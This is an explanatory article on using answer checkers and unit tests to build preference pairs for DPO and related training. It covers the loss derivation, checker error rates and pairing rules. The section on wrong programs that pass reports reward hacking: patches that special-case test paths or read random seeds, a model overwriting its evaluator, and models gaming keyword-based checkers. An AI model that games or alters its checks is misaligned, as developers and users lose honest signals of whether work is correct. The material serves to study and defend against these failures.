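# Building preference pairs from checked answers and unit tests for mathematics and code

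## Background: checked solutions and direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one better and one worse. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often identify the better one by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running code against tests. A developer can therefore have a model attempt many problems, mark the attempts without human judges, pair right ones with wrong ones and train the model on the pairs.

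### One problem and four solutions

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The question is how many cookies each person gets, and the recorded answer is 6. Suppose a language model attempts this problem four times, with some randomness in its choice of words.

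| Solution | Reasoning | Final answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | right |
| B | two dozen is 24; 4 × 24 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | right |
| C | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 10 = 80; 80 ÷ 16 = 5 | 5 | wrong |
| D | two dozen is 24; 24 ÷ 16 = 1.5 | 1.5 | wrong |

A *solution* is one such attempt, including both the reasoning and the final answer. The *checker* is the program that produced the last column. Here it compares only the final number with 6 and ignores the reasoning, so a solution that reaches 6 through faulty steps would pass, a weakness that Cobbe and colleagues noted. For a programming problem, the checker is a test suite, which runs the submitted program on set inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Papers often call a checker a "verifier", although Cobbe and colleagues used that word for a second neural network trained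 to estimate whether a solution is correct.

The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a problem $x$, the policy $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible solution $y$. The model writes a solution one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the solution's probability is a product of many token probabilities. This product is usually tiny, so the formulas use its logarithm.

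The *solve rate* $p$ of a problem is the probability that a solution sampled from the current policy gets the verdict "right". For Beth's cookies, two of the four solutions are right, so we can estimate the solve rate at 0.5, but only roughly with so few samples. A *preference pair* has a *chosen* solution that the checker marked right and a *rejected* solution to the same problem that it marked wrong. The table gives four possible pairs, since either A or B can be paired with either C or D.

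### Ways of using the verdicts

The simplest method is to discard C and D and fine-tune the model on A and B, adjusting its weights to make those solutions more probable. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) did this repeatedly with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. In each round, the model wrote reasoning and an answer for every training question. *STaR* kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the resulting model for the next round. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the method reached 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. Problems that the model never solves contribute no training examples. To get examples from them, *STaR* showed the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training.

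*Rejection sampling fine-tuning* is the same idea without the loop. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 solutions per GSM8K problem, dropped the wrong ones and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, reached 41.7% accuracy, up from 35.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. A lack of distinct solutions limited the gains. The 7B model produced on average 53 right solutions per problem, but only about five were distinct. A 33B model produced 89, of which fewer than three were distinct, and did not improve. Pooling solutions from several models raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to 49.3%. These scores are useful for comparing training methods but are a poor guide to what AI can do now, since GPT-4 already scored 92% on GSM8K in the comparison in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

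Under either procedure, C and D have no effect on the model. Zelikman and colleagues show why formally. Their method approximates gradient ascent on the expected number of right answers, with a reward of 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong solutions contribute nothing to the gradient. Yet a wrong solution does contain information. C matches A up to its error, which is taking a dozen to be ten. DPO trains on A and C together, and its loss falls when A becomes more probable relative to C.

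The verdict can also serve directly as a reward in online reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps producing fresh solutions during training and each update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Two algorithms dominate this literature:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, alternates between sampling from the policy and making several updates on the samples. It weights each token by an *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected, and takes the expectation from a second trained network, the value function. To keep updates small, it removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction (20%, say) away from its value at sampling time.
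- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, dispenses with the value function, typically a network about as large as the policy itself. It samples a group of solutions to one problem and sets the advantage of each to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 for the cookie problem have a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so A and B receive an advantage of +1 and C and D one of −1.

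### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective that developers were already using for reinforcement learning from human feedback. It asks for a policy that earns a high reward without straying far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

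Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of problems, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for solution $y$ to problem $x$. The *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training, though some methods occasionally update it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over solutions sampled from $\pi$; it is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The number $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

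This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

This is because the objective for a single problem can be written as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

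The best policy is thus the reference model with its solutions reweighted by reward. If the reward is a checker's 1 or 0, the reweighting multiplies the probability of every right solution, relative to every wrong one, by the same factor $e^{1/\beta}$. A solve rate of 0.5 under the reference model would rise to about 0.73 for $\beta = 1$ and above 0.9999 for $\beta = 0.1$. A solve rate of exactly zero would stay at zero for any $\beta$.

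Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because the sum runs over every possible solution. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by turning the formula about, so that it expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

They then put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. According to that model a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both solutions, so it cancels. Fitting the policy to the observed preferences by maximum likelihood then amounts to minimising the DPO loss:

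$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m)\big],\qquad m=\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l),\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The average now runs over preference pairs, with $y_w$ the chosen solution and $y_l$ the rejected one (for "winner" and "loser"). For any solution $y$, $\Delta(y)$ is the change in its log-probability relative to the reference model. The *margin* $m$ is this change for the chosen solution minus the same change for the rejected one. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, the margin is initially 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose after some updates the log-probability of the chosen solution A rises from −20 to −18 and that of the rejected solution C falls from −21 to −24. The margin is then 2 + 3 = 5, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss for this pair drops to about 0.47.

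A rule-based checker fits the derivation imperfectly. Bradley–Terry describes a judge who sometimes prefers the worse response, and the frequency of these reversals indicates how far apart the two rewards are. A rule-based checker prefers A to C every time. In the model, that certainty corresponds to an infinite difference in reward, so the loss on such a pair keeps falling however large the margin grows. The result of training therefore depends heavily on its length and step size, and the solve rates computed above for the ideal policy no longer predict what DPO will produce.

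Many reasoning experiments add a negative log-likelihood term (*NLL term*) to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen solution. The term equals $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ divided by the length of the solution, where the experimenter sets the weight $\alpha$.

The DPO loss does not require the pairs to be recent or to come from the model being trained. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies training by a number $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates solutions. Training is *online* when $s = 1$, *offline* when all solutions date from before the first update, and *semi-online* in between. Solutions are *on-policy* if they come from the current policy rather than an older version or a different model. DPO began as an offline method, and a common extension repeats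 it in *rounds*, each a full cycle of sampling, checking, pairing and training.

### What a checker replaces and what it needs

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a developer fits a reward model (a network that outputs a score) to their judgements, and PPO trains the policy against that score. DPO removes the reward model but still needs the comparisons, which a checker can supply. In online reinforcement learning, a checker can also replace the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes training open models from the Llama family, named this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The method keeps the objective above but replaces the learned reward with a function that returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Adding a reward model's score to this reward gave noisier results and did worse on GSM8K.

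*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives two reasons for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks. They are prone to reward hacking in long training runs, where the policy finds responses that score well without being good, and retraining them takes a lot of compute. Having a model grade its own work would also remove the need for human raters, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* that the existing method was ineffective on mathematics and could lower performance.

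Rules can be fooled too, and they apply only where there is something to check against. *Tulu 3* drew about 15,000 mathematics problems, each with a reference answer, from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a harder set taken from competitions. Lanchantin and colleagues started with a much larger collection, NuminaMath, but had to remove proofs, which are hard to judge by answer matching, multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right without useful reasoning, and synthetic problems, whose stored answers might be wrong. That left 261,440 problems. Test suites are scarce for code, and *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gathered problems and unit tests from competitive programming sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces. The difficulty of the problems also matters, because four right solutions or four wrong ones can't form a preference pair. GRPO can't learn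 from such a group either, since every advantage in it is zero.

### From 2023 to 2025

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, but early attempts to apply it to reasoning did poorly. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) applied it to a 34B Code Llama model on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. With up to ten submissions per problem, the model solved 15.2% of the test problems after ordinary fine-tuning and none after DPO, while PPO with test results as the reward reached 22.4%. The comparison disadvantages DPO because its pairs came from programs in the dataset and not from the model's own attempts, but an iterative version using the model's own programs still solved only 3.2%. In mathematics, *Self-Explore* (2024) reports a case in which DPO on answer-checked pairs moved accuracy on MATH from 34.82%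 to 34.92%. Better results came the same year, notably from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which combined checked pairs with the NLL term and several rounds. Attention then shifted to online methods. In January 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* described a model trained by GRPO with answer matching and test cases as its main reward, whose accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. GRPO became widely used for training reasoning models. DPO still required less compute than PPO. In the general preference tuning that preceded *Tulu 3*'s work with checkers, a DPO run took about 4 hours on one server and a PPO run about 28 hours on two.

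## How answer checkers and unit tests label a solution

DPO and GRPO both train a model on the checker's labels, so any wrong labels become part of the training data. Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while test suites more often accept wrong programs. These two errors harm preference pairs in different ways.

### From a written solution to a verdict

Suppose a problem's recorded answer is 1/2 and a solution ends with 0.5. An answer checker typically reaches its verdict in four steps:

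1. *Extract.* The prompt tells the model to put its final answer in a fixed place, usually inside `\boxed{}`, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX. The checker copies out the contents, here 0.5.
2. *Normalise.* The checker removes differences that have no mathematical meaning, such as extra spaces. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, also translated LaTeX into plain text and converted fractions to decimals, which would turn the recorded 1/2 into 0.5.
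3. *Compare.* The checker tests whether the two normalised answers are equal.
4. *Return a verdict.* The result is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they are not.

The strictest comparison is *exact match*, which requires the two strings of characters to be identical. Pang and colleagues used it, and it suits GSM8K, where the answers are plain numbers. It works less well on competition mathematics. One problem in the MATH collection asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, if each has a 1/5 chance of having it. The recorded answer is 448/15625. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes an exact-match checker that rejected a model's answer of 0.028672, which is the same number.

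Math-Verify, an open-source tool from Hugging Face, instead parses both answers as mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equivalent. Lanchantin and colleagues chose it so that 2/4, 0.5 and 1/2 would count as the same answer. Another design tries the fastest comparison first. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audits a checker of this kind, which compares the strings, then the numerical values with a tolerance of 0.01%, and finally uses the algebra library SymPy to look for symbolic equivalence. Symbolic algebra can run for a long time, so Xin stopped each check after five seconds.

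Some problems don't suit these steps, so Lanchantin and colleagues removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems from NuminaMath. A random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, though Pang and colleagues did train on ARC, a multiple-choice science test. If a synthetic problem's recorded answer is wrong, the checker rejects every correct solution and accepts any that reaches the same wrong answer.

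*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering training questions for easily checked answers led to poor performance on questions whose answers are hard to check. Proof assistants such as Lean can check proofs mechanically, but only in a formal language. Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not express the intended problem, as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out.

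### Running a program against tests

For a programming problem, the checker extracts the code from the response and runs it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where a faulty program can't damage anything outside it. A time limit stops programs that would otherwise loop forever. The checker normally labels a solution wrong if it crashes, times out or produces even one wrong output.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), which has a short description and three tests for each problem. They first confirmed that the reference programs passed all the tests, which catches broken tests. Their training reward was the share of tests passed, but they counted a program as successful only if it passed all three. The chosen solution in a preference pair should also pass all the tests, since a program that fails one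 of three is still wrong.

Larger tasks follow the same pattern. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, each solution is a *patch*, a set of changes to existing code. The checker applies the patch to a copy of the project inside a Docker container, a packaged environment with the right software versions, and runs the relevant tests.

Passing every test doesn't prove that a program is correct. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [3, 1, 2], [5] and [4, 9]. A program that starts with a maximum of zero and updates it whenever a number in the list is larger will pass all three tests, but it returns 0 for [−2, −7] instead of −2.

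### Errors in mathematical checkers

A *false reject* is a correct solution that the checker marks wrong, and a *false accept* is a wrong solution that it marks correct. In mathematics, false rejects are far more common. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on solutions to problems from four training collections. They used GPT-4o's judgements as the standard, after comparing them with human judgements. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on Skywork-OR1, a harder collection. A typical false reject is "180 minutes" when the recorded answer is "3 hours". The false-reject rate was higher for stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers.

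*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* reports that, on 500 MATH problems, a rule-based checker rejected 52 correct solutions and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 81 correct solutions and accepted 168 wrong ones. Rule-based checkers therefore have an advantage for building preference pairs, because they lose some correct solutions but label very few wrong ones as chosen.

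Many false rejects have trivial causes. Xin rewrote recorded answers in ways that could not change their meaning and submitted the rewrites to four checkers. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% of them in its default configuration and 53.8% when set to read plain expressions. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the default configuration's failures, and adding a full stop after the answer could turn an accept into a reject. These percentages aren't error rates for training, because models don't produce all the rewrites equally often, but the gap between the two configurations shows how much can depend on a setting that papers rarely report. Xin also found systematic false accepts in the checker with the 0.01% tolerance, which accepted every numerical answer that was off by one when the recorded answer was 10,000 or more.

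Xu and colleagues estimated how often solutions that a checker marks wrong are in fact right. They collected 226,000 solutions that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong and asked two language models to re-examine them. Both models judged 38.5% of the solutions to be right, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were answers containing ordinary words, formatting differences, and differences of notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected solutions, not of all right solutions, so a developer drawing rejected solutions at random from this pool would pick a right one more than a third of the time.

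The recorded answers can also be wrong or incomplete. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a set of supposedly incorrect answers from earlier research, found that 16.4% of them were correct, and removed those. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset recorded only one.

An answer checker can also accept faulty reasoning. In the problem of Beth's cookies, a solution that adds the four batches to the two dozen gets 6, which happens to be the recorded answer, so it passes. In *Cliff* (2026), the labels from a teacher model that read the reasoning matched the answer checker's on 85–90% of responses. A noticeable share of the disagreements were accepted solutions whose reasoning the teacher labeled faulty. The teacher makes mistakes too, so the disagreement rate gives only a rough idea of how often reasoning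 is faulty.

### Wrong programs that pass

Test suites can pass incorrect solutions when they contain too few tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, in which expanding the tests 80-fold lowered measured success rates by up to 19.3–28.9%. Test suites can also reject correct solutions, for instance by requiring a detail that the task never mentioned. OpenAI audited 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that at least 59.4% had tests that did this.

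*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) searched for false accepts by asking a language model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. The patches were run in Docker and their behaviour was compared with the reference patch's. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests for 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%. These figures show how many tasks have a loophole that a capable model can find when asked, but they are weak evidence of how often a model trying to solve the task would exploit one. A patch may also differ from the reference on inputs that the issue never mentions, which does not necessarily make it wrong.

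Rajan's study of existing training data is more useful for estimating errors in pairs. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, trained it on attempts whose patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 passing patches, all textually different from the reference fix, and a language model reviewed those whose results also differed from the reference fix's on a case described in the issue. The model classified 60 of the 873 (6.9%) as wrong fixes. Further model reviews gave shares between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person labelled the cases. The same procedure gave 5.4% on a second training set.

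Some of these patches targeted the tests. One contained a special case for the exact path the test checked. Another detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a precomputed table. If such a patch becomes the chosen solution and an honest failed attempt becomes the rejected one, DPO trains the model to write code that targets the tests.

The danger is greater when a program can alter its own checker. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a small model learned to overwrite the evaluator in 99.9% of its attempts, while its true success rate was 1.2%. The sandbox must therefore prevent the program from changing the tests. Adding tests can catch incorrect programs that would otherwise pass, but correct programs must still pass them. In Rajan's repair experiment, 61.9% of the tests written by a language model failed on the reference patch.

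### How errors enter preference pairs

Suppose a checker with false-accept and false-reject rates of 5% each grades 1,000 solutions to one problem, of which 200 are right. It accepts 190 of the right solutions and 40 of the 800 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted solutions are right. It rejects 760 wrong solutions and 10 right ones, so 99% of the rejected solutions are wrong. If 800 of the 1,000 solutions are right instead, 99% of the accepted solutions are right, but only 83% of the rejected ones are wrong.

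In general, let $q$ be the probability that a sampled solution is truly right, $a$ the false-accept rate and $b$ the false-reject rate. The solve rate $p$, which counts the checker's verdicts, is then $(1-b)q+a(1-q)$, and it equals $q$ for a perfect checker. If the developer draws each side of a pair at random from the accepted and the rejected solutions, the chance that each label is correct is

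$$P_{\text{chosen}}=\frac{(1-b)\,q}{(1-b)\,q+a\,(1-q)},\qquad P_{\text{rejected}}=\frac{(1-a)(1-q)}{(1-a)(1-q)+b\,q}$$

$P_{\text{chosen}}$ is the probability that the chosen solution is truly right, and $P_{\text{rejected}}$ is the probability that the rejected one is truly wrong. The table applies the formulas to three checkers. The first has a false-accept rate and a false-reject rate of 5% each. The second makes only false accepts, at an assumed rate of 10%, as a weak test suite might. The third makes only false rejects, at the 14% average that Huang and colleagues measured for mathematics.

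| Truly right solutions ($q$) | Both errors 5%: chosen truly right | Both errors 5%: rejected truly wrong | 10% false accepts only: chosen truly right | 14% false rejects only: rejected truly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 99.7% | 34% | 99% |
| 20% | 83% | 99% | 71% | 97% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 91% | 88% |
| 80% | 99% | 83% | 98% | 64% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 50% | 99.5% | 27% |

When a model rarely solves a problem, nearly all its solutions are wrong, and even if only a small fraction of these are accepted, they can outnumber the accepted solutions that are right. The chosen solution in a pair may then be wrong. Most doubtful pairs for code with weak tests come from such problems. For mathematics with a rule-based checker, they come mainly from problems that the model nearly always solves, where the rejected solution may be right.

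A checker that sometimes accepts wrong solutions also creates pairs for problems the model can't solve at all, which should yield none. With a false-accept rate of 5% and 30 independent samples, there is a 79% chance that the checker accepts at least one, and every resulting pair has a wrong solution on the chosen side.

Few of the bad pairs are fully reversed, with a wrong solution chosen over a right one. In the example with 5% errors and $q=0.2$, about 0.2% of pairs are reversed, while 17% contain two wrong solutions. At $q=0.8$, 17% contain two right solutions, which may differ only in form. If the checker accepts "1/2" and rejects "1/2.", DPO will teach the model to leave out the full stop, which is harmless but unrelated to mathematics.

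Real checkers' error rates vary across problems and solutions, but the formulas treat them as constant. Huang and colleagues found more false rejects on harder collections, so the contrast between easy and hard problems is probably weaker in practice. Errors also cluster on particular problems. If a model always writes its answer to a problem in a form the checker can't parse, the checker rejects every solution and the problem drops out of the training data.

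### Training with faulty verdicts

Several experiments suggest that training can still work when many of the rewards are wrong. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO and reversed all the rewards for a randomly chosen share of questions. With 40% of questions reversed, the model still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, against 75.85% with clean rewards. Training failed at 50%, where the reward carries no information.

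Plesner and colleagues ran a similar test on code with Qwen3 8B and GRPO, flipping the test results for all solutions in a group. With up to 20% of groups flipped, average performance stayed within one percentage point of clean training, although the confidence intervals include larger losses. Flipping the results of individual solutions seemed to do more harm. At a 10% flip rate, the best score on held-out problems was 0.864 with individual flips, 0.891 with group flips, and 0.900 with clean training, but the 0.864 figure is based on only two runs.

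The arithmetic of GRPO explains part of this tolerance. Reversing every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability $\epsilon$, the average advantage is $(1-2\epsilon)$ times the clean one, so it still points the right way as long as $\epsilon$ is below one half. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a more general condition, $J = 1-a-b > 0$. Random errors mainly slow learning while $J$ is positive, but the model gets worse when $J$ is negative. Experiments on programming tasks reproduced the boundary at zero. The two errors aren't equally harmful, though. Gupta and Joshi report results from the same research in which, with $J=0.3$ in both cases, accuracy was 16.0 when false rejects dominated and 14.6 when false accepts did, compared with 20.8 with a clean checker.

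All of these experiments used online reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence about DPO. A similar cancellation occurs at DPO's first update, when every pair has equal weight. If errors depend only on whether a solution is right, the wrong solutions on the chosen and rejected sides cancel on average, as do the right ones. This leaves the clean update multiplied by $P_{\text{chosen}}+P_{\text{rejected}}-1$. For the checker with 5% errors, this factor is 0.81 at both $q=0.2$ and $q=0.8$. For the mathematical checker in the last column of the table, it falls to 0.27 at $q=0.95$. The analogy weakens after the first update because online training draws new solutions with new random errors, whereas offline DPO reuses the same mislabelled pairs and can end up fitting them.

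Tolerance for wrong labels also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in experiments by Lv and colleagues when 30% of rewards were reversed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced recorded answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still generalised to new problems when almost all the training answers were corrupt, while Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems.

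Some of Qwen's apparent robustness may come from having seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated calculations, where only correct rewards produced solid gains. Zhu and Kang trained the same model on their cleaned set of wrong answers, and it finished 8–10 points below a model trained on correct ones. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. The wrong answers were ones the model itself tended to give, not random errors.

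Whether a model can learn to trigger a checker's error matters more than how often the error occurs. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimals and deliberately added faults to the checker. Rejecting right answers in a certain format only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid the format. Accepting any response that contained a particular keyword did lasting damage to accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a fault-free checker, 64.3% when the keyword was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". The model rewarded for "Certainly" added the word to mostly sound reasoning, while the one rewarded for "python" wrote code and invented the output.

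By this standard, a weak test suite is dangerous mainly when it has a loophole that the model can find repeatedly. Gupta and Joshi describe a study on MBPP in which weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. The same number of false accepts could do far more harm if they all rewarded the same trick, such as recognising the test's inputs.

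False rejects are easier to repair than false accepts because a developer can recheck the rejected solutions. Huang and colleagues used a small language model to do this, which raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and increased training time by about a quarter. The second checker needs care because the policy learned to fool some models that the researchers had trained specifically for the job. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer observes during ordinary training is generally not enough to detect false accepts. Detecting them takes separate information about correctness, such as an audit of a sample of accepted solutions.

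## Sampling solutions and choosing which ones to pair

Once the checker works, the developer still has to decide how many solutions to sample and which right one to set against which wrong one. Pang and colleagues used a procedure that later methods mostly keep, changing only the number of samples or the choice of pairs:

1. *Sample.* Draw $N$ solutions to each problem from the current policy.
2. *Check.* Run the checker on every solution.
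3. *Split.* Put the solutions it accepts in one list and those it rejects in another.
4. *Drop.* Leave the problem out if either list is empty.
5. *Pair.* Form one or more preference pairs, each with a chosen solution from the first list and a rejected one from the second.
6. *Trim.* Remove pairs that contain a solution too long to train on.

One experiment on MATH sampled 20 solutions per problem and formed up to 15 pairs from them. The 7,500 training problems could have given 112,500 pairs but gave about 75,000, because some problems had no correct or no incorrect solutions and some solutions were too long.

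### How often a problem yields a pair

Suppose a problem has solve rate $p$ and the $N$ solutions are independent samples. All of them are right with probability $p^N$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$. These two outcomes exclude each other, so the chance of getting at least one solution of each kind is

$$P_{\text{pair}}=1-p^N-(1-p)^N$$

| Solve rate $p$ | $N=4$ | $N=8$ | $N=30$ | $N=100$ |
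|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 99% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 59% | 83% | 99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 34% | 57% | 96% | >99.9% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 19% | 34% | 79% | 99% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 4% | 8% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3% | 10% |

The model therefore learns mostly from problems of middling difficulty. With eight samples, a problem that the model solves half the time almost always contributes a pair. If training raises its solve rate to 0.95, it contributes about a third of the time, and at 0.99 about one time in thirteen. The number of pairs falls as the model improves, unless the model starts solving problems that used to be too hard quickly enough to replace those it has mastered. On the science questions of ARC, the number of pairs that Pang and colleagues collected fell from about 20,000 to 5,000 in three rounds.

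The average solve rate of a collection is a poor predictor of how many preference pairs it will produce. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, the average is 50% but the collection produces no pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of the NuminaMath problems in each training batch.

A fixed $N$ also spends samples inefficiently. A developer could instead keep sampling until both verdicts have appeared, which takes on average

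$$1+\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1-p}{p}$$

solutions: the first one, plus the expected wait for the other verdict. That is 3 solutions at $p=0.5$, about 20 at $p=0.05$ and about 100 at $p=0.01$. *HS-STaR* (2025), a method for repeated self-training, acts on the same idea by estimating each problem's difficulty first and then reallocating the sampling budget. A simpler option is to restrict the problems. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the training of the Ling language models, gives 0.2 to 0.6 as an example of the range of solve rates it kept. With eight samples, at least 83% of such problems would yield a pair.

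### Rules for picking the pairs

Lanchantin and colleagues drew one right and one wrong solution at random. Pang and colleagues went down the lists of right and wrong solutions together, returning to the top of a list whenever it ran out, until they had $K$ pairs. *HS-STaR* forms as many pairs as the shorter list allows without reusing a solution. A developer can also pair every right solution with every wrong one, or use a reward model to pick the best right solution and the worst wrong one. The table applies these rules to the four solutions to Beth's cookie problem and to a harder problem with one right solution in eight.

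| Rule | A and B right, C and D wrong | One right, seven wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One random pair | any one of the four possible pairs | the right solution with a random wrong one |
| Going down both lists, $K=4$ | A–C, B–D, A–C, B–D | the right solution with four wrong ones |
| Each solution once | A–C, B–D | one pair |
| Every right with every wrong | A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D | seven pairs |
| Best against worst by score | one pair | the right solution with the lowest-scoring wrong one |

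The pairing rule determines how much each problem counts in training. Suppose a problem has $N$ sampled solutions, each right with probability $p$. Pairing every right solution with every wrong one yields $N(N-1)p(1-p)$ pairs on average, because there are $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs of different samples and each is right-then-wrong with probability $p(1-p)$. For $N=8$ that is 14 pairs at $p=0.5$ but only 2.7 at $p=0.05$, so problems the model solves about half the time carry the most weight in the loss. If one random pair is used per problem, every problem with at least one right and one wrong solution counts equally. Lanchantin and colleagues averaged the loss over all pairs of a problem, which also gives problems equal weight, and saw no substantial difference from using a single random pair.

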